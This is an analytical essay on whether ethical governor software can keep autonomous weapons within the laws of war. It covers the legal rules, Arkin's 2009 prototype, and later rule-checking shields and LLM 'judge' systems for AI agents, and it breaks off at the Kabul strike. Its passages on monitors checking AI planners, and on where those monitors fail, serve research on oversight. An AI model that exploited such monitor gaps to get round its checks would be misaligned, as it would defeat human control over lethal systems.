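# Can Machines Judge a Situation Well Enough for Built-in Rules to Prevent Unlawful Killing?

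## What the law requires an attacker to know before firing

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Land mines are a crude example, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors register a match, also qualify. One proposed safeguard is an ethical governor, software between the weapon's controller and the parts that fire. It checks each proposed strike against coded rules from the laws of war and blocks strikes that break them. The governor can apply these rules only to the facts it receives, and an attacker must know a great many facts to comply with the laws of war.

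Suppose two states are at war and a drone from one of them is circling over a village that the other holds. Its camera shows a low building with a red crescent on the roof. Five men stand at the gate, three of them with rifles, and a sixth lies on a stretcher. Before anyone may lawfully fire on the group, somebody needs answers to at least these questions:

- Are the riflemen enemy soldiers, clinic guards, or villagers who own guns?
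- If they are civilians, are they taking part in the fighting at this moment?
- Is the man on the stretcher wounded, and has any of the others given up?
- Is the building a working clinic, and has anyone used it to harm the attacker's forces?
- Who else is inside or close by, and how many of them would the blast hurt?
- What would the attacker gain militarily from killing these men?
- Would another weapon, a later moment or a warning spare people?

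The presence of rifles at a clinic is not enough to make it a lawful target. The main text on attacks is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Under its Article 13, a civilian clinic keeps its protection even if sentries guard it, staff carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, wounded soldiers are being treated there, or guns taken from those soldiers are still in the building. The clinic loses protection only if someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy outside its humanitarian function, and only after a warning has been ignored.

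### The rules and their wording

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The United States, Iran and Pakistan had signed but not ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey had not signed it. Customary law, however, binds states whatever treaties they have signed. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes humanitarian law, matches each of the Protocol's central rules to a rule of customary law in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

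Apart from the agreements on mines, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so for now the general rules apply. A United Nations arms conference in Geneva came close to starting negotiations on such a treaty in November 2026. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the conference instead decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" after Russia refused the word "negotiate". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributed the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

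**Distinction** is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Article 48 of the Protocol obliges the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, "at all times". Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to a few related categories of fighter. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A hotel can therefore be a military objective while troops occupy it and stop being one when they leave.

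Civilians can lose their immunity too. Article 51 protects them "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", and both the time and the directness are hard to establish from outside. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If the thief is helping the enemy, the theft is direct participation, and soldiers may attack the thief while it lasts. A thief who means to sell the weapons for personal gain stays immune from attack, even though footage of the two thefts could be identical.

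Combatants gain protection from attack when they are **hors de combat**, or out of the fight. Article 41 covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or whom wounds or sickness have left unconscious or otherwise unable to resist, provided that the person abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. The protection applies to a person who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as hors de combat, so failing to notice is a poor excuse. The article dates from 1977 and includes no guidance on what a sensor should recognise. A soldier's status can change within seconds, so an assessment that was right when a drone took off may be wrong when it fires.

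**Proportionality** applies even when the target is lawful. Article 51 forbids an attack if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that the attacker may expect would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The attacker must forecast both the harm and the advantage, and there is no agreed scale for comparing them. The ICRC also counts reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, such as harm to patients who go untreated the following month if the building in the village is the only clinic for miles. Lawyers also disagree about how to measure the military advantage. Several states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, measure it across an attack "as a whole" rather than strike by strike. The ICRC accepts this where the strikes form one concerted operation, as when loitering weapons hit separate radars to disable a single air-defence system.

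The rules on **precautions in attack**, in Article 57, come closest to imposing a duty to know. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that no special protection covers it. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and give effective advance warning when civilians may be harmed, unless circumstances do not permit. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

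"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, both humanitarian and military, so the law requires effort rather than certainty. The attacker must keep its information current until launch and, where feasible, during the attack. The ICRC adds that an attacker cannot use the limits of an autonomous weapon as an excuse. If a slower weapon would allow a person to intervene and would spare civilians, the rules may require its use.

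### How sure is sure enough

If an attacker has done everything feasible to establish a person's status and is still in doubt, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as a civilian. Article 52 creates a narrower presumption for objects. It covers only those normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption or how much evidence removes it.

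The United States long resisted a presumption of civilian status. Its 2015 *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained one, and until 2023 the manual also warned that such a presumption would probably increase the risk to civilians. The 2023 revision reversed this position and requires commanders to presume that a person or object is immune from attack unless the available information indicates a military objective. Commanders need an honest and genuine belief that the target is a military objective, and mere speculation is not enough, but the manual expressly disclaims any "fixed standard of evidence or proof". What is reasonable depends on the time available, the danger to civilians if the judgement is wrong, the risk to friendly forces and the military advantage at stake.

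Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former army intelligence officer, finds this unsatisfying. In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series of commentaries published at West Point, he argues that a presumption is only as strong as the proof needed to rebut it. Jurors who hear that a defendant is presumed innocent learn almost nothing until they are also told what the prosecution must prove. "Good faith" describes the commander's state of mind, and a commander can be sincere but unreasonable. Corn had earlier proposed that the required amount of information should vary with the type of operation. Critics replied that the law cannot be clearer than a standard of reasonableness.

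This dispute matters more for a machine than for an officer, because an officer can apply a standard without putting a number on it, while a programmer has to write something down. If the programmer uses a minimum level of certainty, the treaty doesn't specify what it should be. The American list of circumstances suggests that the right level would differ from one attack to the next.

### From a sensor reading to a legal status

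The person responsible for an autonomous weapon also needs information earlier. On the ICRC's reading, humans must judge whether an attack is lawful, and since nobody intervenes after activation, they must judge every strike the weapon might carry out beforehand. Anything that changes later can affect the outcome only through the machine. The machine works from a target profile, which *Target profiles* (2020) defines as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. The paper is by Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises new weapons.

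The machine's part of the work is situational assessment, which means turning sensor readings and stored data into statements about who and what is present, what they are doing and how the law applies to them. This takes five steps, some harder than others.

*Detecting an object* means establishing that something is there, such as a warm shape by a wall. A sensor can do this by measuring physical properties such as heat, movement and shape, unless darkness, weather or a smoke screen prevents it.

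*Classifying the object* means labeling the shape as, for example, a person, a pickup truck or a rifle. Somebody on the ground could confirm whether the label is correct, so engineers can test the software on known cases and count its mistakes.

Judging a person's conduct takes a sequence of images and some idea of the person's purpose. A camera can record a man bending down with a rifle, but the images may not show whether he is laying it aside to surrender or getting ready to aim it.

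*Relating the object to its surroundings* draws on information from outside the frame. Rifles at a clinic gate mean something different from rifles in a trench, but a machine with no category for clinics cannot make the comparison. A visible red crescent on the roof helps, as does a stored list of protected sites, but an attacker cannot assume that the list is complete. *Additional Protocol I of 1977* only invites the parties to notify each other of where their medical units are, and an attacker must respect a clinic even without such notice.

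The last step is *inferring legal status*, which depends on membership, intention and cause rather than physical facts. Maya Brehm, in Article 36's policy note *Targeting people* (2019), argues that detecting a firearm does not make its holder a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location.

Brehm's point is probably too strong for a uniformed soldier in open battle, because the law gives weight to appearances. Article 44 obliges combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack, or at least to carry their arms openly. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by feigning civilian status, but it permits camouflage and decoys, so a sensor will often encounter lawful deception. Brehm's point applies fully at the clinic gate, where a guard and a fighter may carry the same rifle.

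A tank or a warship is military by nature, so classifying it correctly comes close to settling its legal status. The ICRC contrasts two weapons. One responds to the sonar signature and shape of a type of enemy submarine, and a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger it. The other targets utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, and civilians fleeing in similar trucks could easily trigger it.

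### Names for the errors

A **false target** is a civilian or other protected person whom the machine classifies as a lawful target. A **missed protection** is a protected person, object or status that the machine fails to detect, such as a clinic whose painted emblem has faded. Both errors occur together if the software correctly labels a man on a stretcher as an enemy soldier but overlooks the wound that protects him.

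How often such errors occur depends partly on the **base rate**, the share of the people or objects in view that are lawful targets. The base rate is close to 100% in a column of tanks and 0.5% in a market crowd of 400 that includes two fighters.

Recognition software usually gives each label a certainty score. **Calibration** is how closely those scores match actual accuracy. In well-calibrated software, about 90% of the labels scored at 90% are correct. Software can lose its calibration through **distribution shift**, a difference between the conditions it was trained on and those it is used in. Nightfall, bad weather and enemy countermeasures can each cause such a shift.

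Three views dominate the dispute over whether a governor can keep a weapon lawful despite such errors. Some roboticists and lawyers hold that machines under a governor could outperform soldiers, who also misread situations and sometimes break rules they know. Others hold that machines cannot understand a battlefield, so the information the rules depend on will never be reliable enough. A middle group thinks coded rules can work only for narrow tasks in restricted settings, against targets such as missiles or radars and in places without civilians.

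## How an ethical governor decides whether to allow a strike

Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built a prototype governor at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2009, with funding from the US Army. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018), a survey of software that reasons about ethics, says the field generally credits Arkin's group with the first working example.

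The name comes from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the machinery within safe limits. Arkin's version checks strikes that the rest of the drone's software has proposed, and does not look for targets itself.

### From sensor readings to true-or-false statements

The behavioural controller, the software that picks the drone's next action, first proposes a lethal response. If that response is classed as unethical, the governor replaces it with a null response, so the drone does not fire. The governor also notifies the operator and the planning software, which can look for another course of action.

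The governor needs a description of the scene to sort ethical responses from unethical ones. For each possible target, the perception system supplies a pair, (p, λ), where p is a perceptual class, such as "combatant" or "noncombatant", and λ is the certainty score. Each relevant class also has a threshold, τ, which someone sets before the mission. Suppose τ for combatants is 0.95. A man whom the software classes as a combatant with λ = 0.97 is eligible for attack, subject to all the later checks, while a man with λ = 0.90 is not. The drone could manoeuvre to raise the second man's score, perhaps by taking a closer look. The design includes no recommended value for τ, and the treaty does not specify how much doubt is too much, so whoever prepares the mission has to decide.

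An evidence generator then combines the perception data with the proposed action, mission data such as the boundaries of the permitted area, and outside intelligence. The intelligence would come from the Global Information Grid, the US military's information network, and would be used to revise the target's identification. The designers expected to use probabilities for this but had not yet chosen a method.

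Each time the controller proposes an action, the generator produces a new set of logical assertions, for example that the target is inside a designated kill zone or close to a medical facility. It posts them on an "evidence blackboard", a shared memory that the rule-checking software reads.

This step discards most of the information about uncertainty. A target that barely clears τ and one scored at 0.999 both produce the assertion "target is discriminated", so the rules apply to both in the same way.

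### What a rule looks like

The governor has prohibitions, which forbid a strike, and obligations, which require one. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement, the orders on when a force may shoot in a particular operation, while prohibitions can also come from the laws of war. The software keeps the laws of war in a long-term memory that carries over from mission to mission, and changing that memory requires two-key permission. It keeps the current mission's rules of engagement in a short-term memory.

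Each rule is a record with seven fields. The designers' worked example protects cultural landmarks:

| Field | Purpose | Cultural landmark rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Where the rule comes from | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the rule applies on this mission | Active |
| Brief description | A label for people to read | Cultural proximity prohibition |
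| Full description | The underlying law or order in words | Nobody may attack cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Classification | Groups rules so that the software can apply them in order | Left out of the example |
| Logical form | The condition that the software tests | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The descriptions let an operator find out why the governor blocked a strike. The software tests only the logical form. If both halves of the formula are true, the strike breaks the rule.

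Unlike the full description, which protects buildings, the formula protects everyone near them, including soldiers whom an attacker could lawfully kill without hitting a building. The formula also specifies no distance, so a programmer must already have decided, somewhere in the evidence generator, how close counts as "within proximity".

The prototype's rule on hospitals is also stricter than the law. As described, it allows attacks on civilian hospitals "in no circumstances", whereas a misused clinic can lose its protection under Additional Protocol I. Both simplifications make the drone hold fire more often than the law requires. This is safer for civilians but could endanger troops waiting for the drone's support.

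### The order of the checks

The algorithm runs only while someone has authorised the drone to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and a person has assumed responsibility. It then works through the following steps.

1. The software checks whether the target is sufficiently discriminated, meaning that λ has reached τ. If not, the drone may not attack.
2. A component called the constraint interpreter evaluates every active prohibition. All of them must be false, and a single true one blocks the strike.
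3. The interpreter evaluates the obligations. At least one must be true. If none is, the drone continues its mission without firing.
4. The collateral damage estimator searches for a weapon and a release position that keep the expected harm within a set limit.
5. The lethality permitter, the gateway to the drone's actuators, lets the strike through.

If a strike fails at step 2, the software checks whether a target that the drone identified earlier has since surrendered or been wounded. If so, it reclassifies that person as a noncombatant and tells friendly forces to take them prisoner. Otherwise the drone reports the problem and replans. For the riflemen at the village clinic, the strike would fail at step 2 if the blackboard held an assertion that a medical facility was nearby.

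Step 3 allows a strike only if the mission's orders explicitly oblige the drone to make it, which is more restrictive than most people would expect. If the orders mention only convoys and tanks, the drone won't strike an enemy truck, even if the truck is a lawful target. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, defend this choice as a way to keep track of responsibility. If every strike needs an explicit obligation, some identifiable person wrote the order behind it and another accepted that order before launch. If permission were enough, the drone itself would choose which lawful killings to carry out.

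### Choosing a weapon and a release position

The collateral damage estimator handles proportionality, and it needs numbers. For each weapon, the designers entered the chance of neutralising a given type of target and the radius within which the weapon would hurt people or damage buildings. These are the entries for a small convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Combatant casualty radius | Noncombatant casualty radius | Structural damage radius |
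|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 guided bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The estimator begins with the most effective weapon and tries every release position from which that weapon would neutralise the target. It discards positions that would break a prohibition. For the rest it calculates "carnage", a total that covers structural damage and casualties among noncombatants, combatants and friendly forces, and it keeps the position with the lowest figure. It then checks that figure against a table of tolerated damage, in which 1 stands for the least military necessity and 5 for the most:

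| Military necessity | Most collateral damage tolerated |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

If the carnage is too high, or if every position breaks a prohibition, the estimator moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If it has tried every weapon without success, the governor suppresses the strike.

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan call both the weapon statistics and the table hypothetical, so it would be unfair to judge the design by those values. But whatever the values, the search stops at the first weapon whose estimated damage the table permits. If a bomb would cause low damage and the table permits low damage, the estimator selects the bomb without checking whether a missile would have harmed no civilians. That could breach the attacker's duty to minimise civilian harm. The shortcut will often be harmless, because a missile with a 20% chance of success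 is not a real substitute for a bomb with a 90% chance, but the algorithm does not limit the shortcut to such cases.

The table also resolves less of the legal question than it seems to. Its damage levels are words, and a person still has to decide how many deaths count as "low" and which targets deserve a 4. At level 5 it permits any amount of damage, although the Protocol's ban on excessive harm has no exception for important targets. A commander could enter more defensible values, but the commander would then be making the proportionality judgement in advance, and the software would only look up the answer.

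### Two simulated missions

The team tested the prototype in MissionLab, a program for specifying and simulating robot missions. A simulated fixed-wing drone carrying four Hellfires and two GBU-12 bombs flew a set path and was authorized to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two kill zones. The designers deliberately made the controller try to attack every identified enemy by default, which gave the governor something to restrain. They set military necessity at 2 because the area held no known high-priority targets.

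In the first published scenario, enemy soldiers have gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The drone identifies them and the controller orders an attack. The evidence generator records that the target has been identified, is inside the kill zone, is a muster of troops and is near a cultural landmark, because the designers counted the cemetery as one. The landmark triggers a prohibition, so the governor suppresses the attack and reports to the planning software which rule applied.

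According to Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, the scenario re-enacts an event that the Associated Press reported on 14 September 2006, in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor therefore reached the same result as the officers in charge.

In the other, harder scenario, an enemy convoy is in the second kill zone, with a regional hospital a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition blocks the attack at the outset, and the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" is true. The hospital affects the decision only when the estimator searches for a position from which to release the GBU-12. The estimator rejects one position because it would put the hospital inside the area of structural damage, and it rejects others that would damage the apartments because necessity at this level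 allows only limited harm. It settles on a position that spares both buildings, and the governor permits the strike, although it may kill the people in the taxi.

A human targeting officer might accept the same result or wait a few minutes for the taxi to leave. The estimator's search does not include waiting. It varies the weapon and the release position, whereas the law on precautions also covers timing and warnings.

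Both simulations show that the software could retrieve the relevant constraints, apply them in the right order and find a release position that met them. They do not test recognition, because each begins with the enemy already correctly identified and with the cemetery, hospital, apartments and taxi in the right places. Dennis and Fisher also observe that Arkin's case studies supply the necessary information as part of the scenario. The designers acknowledged this, describing accurate discrimination of targets, with a measure of the uncertainty, as "a major assumption of this research", though they believed engineers could eventually meet it.

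### The operator's share

A governor does not remove people from the decision entirely. Arkin and colleagues added a responsibility advisor, a program that takes the operator through five steps before a mission:

- The operator logs in with a name, a military ID number and the date of the latest training, and the program checks them.
- The operator selects a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
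- The program presents each obligation in plain language, along with related cases from the news, and the operator must accept them one by one.
- It presents any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training.
- The operator types his or her name to accept final responsibility.

The explanations are supposed to cover how the system establishes military necessity and how it determines who is a combatant. In a feasibility experiment, one of the researchers played an inexperienced user on two missions. These were the cemetery mission and one based on footage of an Apache helicopter crew who fired on three insurgents planting a bomb, killed two, and were then told to kill the wounded survivor. The advisor displayed the relevant obligations and prohibitions both times. The experiment could not show whether such reminders change what operators do, which the team was still investigating.

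The operator can also overrule the governor during a mission. An override reverses the governor's verdict, which the software stores in a variable called permission to fire. One operator can stop a strike instantly from the console, but forcing a strike that the governor has blocked requires coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must first read and tick off an explanation of each rule the strike would break. The system then automatically reports the override to higher authorities, and the design also calls for notifying military lawyers and international authorities.

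Once people use the override to force a strike, Arkin and colleagues no longer regard the drone as autonomous. They see it as an extension of the soldiers who gave the order, and hold those soldiers responsible. They are also unsure whether the override should exist. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Walzer, they would reserve it for an "imminent catastrophe", but they concede that it might be wiser to leave it out, so that the system could err only by failing to fire. That limit would apply only to how the system responds to the rules, since a drone without an override can still attack the wrong person if its sensors misidentify him.

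### Governors after 2009

Much of the later work moved away from weapons. Arkin and Jaeeun Shim adapted the governor to healthcare, where it monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease can stiffen a patient's face, and caregivers may then misread the patient's mood. The software detects cues such as a raised voice, turns them into logical statements and prompts a robot to speak or gesture.

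Dennis and Fisher's survey covers several systems that decide in other ways. GenEth learns from professional ethicists which of two actions to prefer. Alan Winfield's group in Bristol built "consequence engines", which simulate how each possible action would affect nearby people and robots and then score the results. Ethan, a system for unmanned aircraft, ranks emergency plans by the principles they would violate. Its developers used model checking, a method that examines all the states a program can reach, to confirm that Ethan chooses a plan that violates a principle only when every alternative is worse.

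That proof applies only when the plans being compared are already described correctly. Dennis and Fisher found the same limitation across the field, where systems either interpreted their surroundings in very simple ways or relied on "some oracle" for the facts. They proposed a new architecture with one central arbiter and several evidential reasoners, each specialising in a matter such as safety or privacy. Engineers could then verify the arbiter's logic separately from the accuracy of the reports it receives. This would make mistakes easier to locate, but a verified arbiter would still act on any false report from the reasoners.

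Fourteen years after the Georgia Tech prototype, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) proposed another system for weapons in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*. Its design is based on NATO's targeting procedure and has two parts. A "cognitive" part, which may use machine learning, generates possible attacks and predicts their results. A "reasoning" part applies explicit tests that a lawyer could inspect. For each attack, the software scores every likely outcome for military advantage and for civilian well-being, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability and adds up the products.

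An attack must then pass five tests, which cover proportionality, minimising harm, the choice between targets of similar value, the commander's goals and treaty limits on weapons. The test for minimising harm compares all the available attacks, whereas Arkin's estimator stops at the first tolerable weapon.

It is still easy to make mistakes when translating the law into formulas, however. In the published proportionality test, an attack passes if its expected military advantage is no greater than a coefficient, p, multiplied by expected civilian well-being, which falls as harm rises. If two attacks would do the same harm, the formula is therefore more likely to reject the one with the greater military advantage, which is the opposite of what proportionality requires. The error would be easy to correct, but a governor would have applied the formula as written.

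Zurek and colleagues also leave recognition outside their model. They treat the function that removes unlawful targets as "granted", but note that in practice it would need sophisticated recognition of objects and situations. They expect such recognition to be feasible soon for tasks such as telling military aircraft from civilian ones, but expect identifying civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities to be much harder.

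### Rule-checking software in 2026

The combat drones that American companies are now building leave the legal judgment to a human supervisor, whereas Arkin assigned it to the constraint interpreter. *Compliance by Design I* (Gerald Mako, Lieber Institute, 2026) describes two programs that fly uncrewed jets for the US Air Force, Anduril's Lattice and Shield AI's Hivemind. Hivemind has independent monitors that resemble a governor because they keep the aircraft's behaviour within preset safety limits, but such limits are much easier to define than a lawful target. Both programs only propose attacks, and the supervisor authorises them.

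Mako warns in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) that operators in this arrangement may rely too heavily on the software's recommendations, especially when they supervise several aircraft at once, and that jamming can disrupt the combined sensor data they depend on.

Other American projects address the period before launch. In the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, researchers write the constraints into an unmanned vessel's mission orders and check the orders for errors of form and meaning, so that a commander can be confident about what the vessel will and will not do. Through its ASIMOV programme, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is developing ways to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how well a machine handles it. The programme is not developing autonomous systems itself, according to DARPA's *autonomy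 standards and ideals with military operational values*.

Researchers also continue to propose governors in Arkin's sense. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) applies the idea to robot arms. It combines symbolic rules with a language-based prediction of the risk in what someone intends the robot to do, but does not cover low-level hazard sensing. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) extends governors from single actions to whole sequences of behaviour and defines "guilt" as a running total of deviations.

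*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes turning rules of engagement and the commander's intent into machine-readable clauses. A "legal interlock", enforced in hardware, would apply these clauses before a system acts. For some classes of attack, several officers would each have a separate interlock, and the weapon could fire only if all of them allowed it. This design could therefore require several approvals for an ordinary strike, whereas Arkin's requires two people to override a refusal.

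Language models can read orders as people write them, which offers a way to avoid translating every rule into logic, but they can also propose unlawful actions. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield built for language-model agents that plan medical evacuations and supply runs. The shield tests each proposed step on a copy of the simulated world and carries it out only if the rules allow it.

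In the leading example, an aircraft is given a protective medical marking and a route across the front line, and then its cargo list is amended. The cargo field appears harmless, but the accompanying text mentions ammunition. No single step breaks a rule, so the shield has to combine the earlier marking, the aircraft's position and the wording of the text to refuse the crossing. It does not assess whether anyone meant to deceive the enemy, because software cannot observe intent.

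In simulation, an agent that did not know the rules reached a forbidden state in most missions without the shield and in none with it. About four in five of the refused missions were still completed lawfully. Kekatos and colleagues point out that their system never places a language model between a sensor and an actuator. The agents read requests and manifests and do not have to identify people through a camera.

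Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) came closer to a governor that reads its own rules of engagement in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*. They simulated a military checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones and ground robots, and wrote 30 rules in ordinary English. When a command arrives, a search program picks the three rules whose wording most resembles it. A language model receives those rules, along with the positions and status of the robots, and drafts a plan. A "JudgeLLM" then checks the plan against the rules.

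The team gave ten commands to each of four small open models. Google's Gemma-2B handled all ten correctly, taking about four seconds each on a desktop computer. The judge passed LLaMA-3.1-8B on eight, but it succeeded on only seven under a strict reading of the rules. Qwen-2.5-7B did worst, failing every command in three of the five categories.

Ten commands are too few to establish reliability. Arkin's design guarantees that the interpreter evaluates every active prohibition before each strike, but in this design a rule that shares few words with the command may never reach the model. The judge is also the same language model as the planner, with different instructions, so it may repeat the planner's mistakes.

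The rules are similar to Arkin's. One forbids lethal or violent force "unless hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence", and another limits the robots to observing and reporting if they suspect that noncombatants are present. The experiment barely tested either rule. None of the ten commands called for an attack, and the one outright test of disobedience was an order to send every robot to the east gate. The simulation also supplied all the data on the robots' surroundings, so no sensor had to confirm anyone's intent.

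## The case that governed machines could do better than soldiers

Soldiers also have to tell fighters from clinic guards, often while tired, frightened or under fire, and they sometimes get it wrong. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin is convinced that armed robots can "perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of performing", though he does not expect them to behave perfectly. If he is right, a governed weapon that makes mistakes could still be worth using, because it would kill fewer civilians than the troops it replaced.

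### Arkin's reasons

Arkin's simplest argument is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier who waits to see whether a man is reaching for a gun may be killed. A commander can accept the loss of a robot, so the robot can hold its fire whenever it is unsure and take a closer look.

A robot would also lack the emotions that lead soldiers to commit crimes, unless engineers built them in. Arkin lists explanations that military writers have given for atrocities, and many are states of mind, such as a wish for revenge after heavy losses, frustration, or pleasure in the power of killing.

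Stress also distorts what people perceive. In "scenario fulfillment", a person under pressure fits new information to what they already expect and ignores whatever contradicts it. Arkin thinks robots need not be vulnerable to this. He also expects them to have better sensors than people, including radar that sees through walls, and to combine data from many sources faster than any person could. A robot working alongside soldiers could also record their conduct and report any abuses, and its presence might make abuses less likely.

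All of this depends on the robot accurately recognising what it sees. Machines could not yet do this in most situations when Arkin, Ulam and Wagner wrote *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, but they believed that machines could eventually do it better than people.

### What American troops reported in 2006

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers comes from a survey by a US Army mental health team in Iraq between August and October 2006. The team collected anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, and asked about battlefield ethics for the first time in this series of surveys.

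About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant hitting or kicking someone, or damaging property, when it was not necessary. Soldiers with high levels of anger or combat exposure were nearly twice as likely to report this as those with low levels, according to Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*. Of all the troops surveyed, 17% agreed that every noncombatant should be treated as an insurgent. Other answers differed between the two services:

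| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Would allow torture to get important information from insurgents | 36% | 39% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite training | 28% | 31% |

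These figures are not exact. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) puts the share of soldiers who would report such a killing at 44%, whereas Arkin's figures imply up to 55%.

The survey probably overstates misconduct across the whole force, because officials chose the units with the most exposure to combat, as AP reported in May 2007. But troops may also have underreported it. The units' own mental health staff handed out the forms, according to Cooper, Newton and Yarvis in *Provision of Mental Health Services in Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07*, and some respondents may have doubted that their answers would stay anonymous.

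Major General Gale Pollock, then the acting Army surgeon general, defended the troops by crediting good leadership with keeping them from acting on bad thoughts (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). This is a fair point about the torture questions, which asked for opinions, but the 10% were reporting things they had done.

The survey's greater weakness for Arkin's purposes is that these answers do not measure how often troops mistook civilians for fighters. A soldier who kicks a prisoner usually knows the prisoner is not a threat. The survey therefore supports Arkin's argument about anger but provides almost no evidence that machines would recognise people better.

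### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes misidentified an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Arkin cites the case as a likely example of scenario fulfillment.

The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The crew decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after first detecting the plane. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs those minutes from the ship's data tapes and testimony.

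Early in the flight, an operator received a transponder code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the airliner was not transmitting that code. The operator had pointed the equipment at the area around Bandar Abbas, and it did not follow the airliner automatically, so it may have picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew labelled the contact an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room questioned the label.

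The airliner was climbing, and the display of the officer tracking it would have shown its altitude steadily increasing, but he reported that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. The officer responsible for air defence passed these reports to the captain without checking his own console. He later testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable rather than to the data. The captain fired when the plane was nine miles away.

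Because the testimony differed so much from the tapes, the Navy sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist to examine how stress had affected the crew. Their report suggested scenario fulfillment as a possible explanation. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

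The altitude error is the best evidence for Arkin's view. The ship's Aegis system had recorded the altitude correctly, and even a simple program could have compared successive readings and found that the plane was climbing. But a machine would also have received the stray transponder code, and if it had relied on that code, it would have labelled the airliner an F-14 too.

Two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. He argued that without the F-14 label the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, a governor with the same rules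 of engagement could have permitted the shot even with perfect altitude data.

Arkin's argument about self-preservation is also weaker here. A ground robot can let an enemy shoot first, but a machine defending a crewed ship would risk the crew's lives by doing so.

### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a Hellfire missile at a car in Kabul, killing three men and seven children, all civilians. Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians, and the people watching the car believed it was about to be used in another attack.

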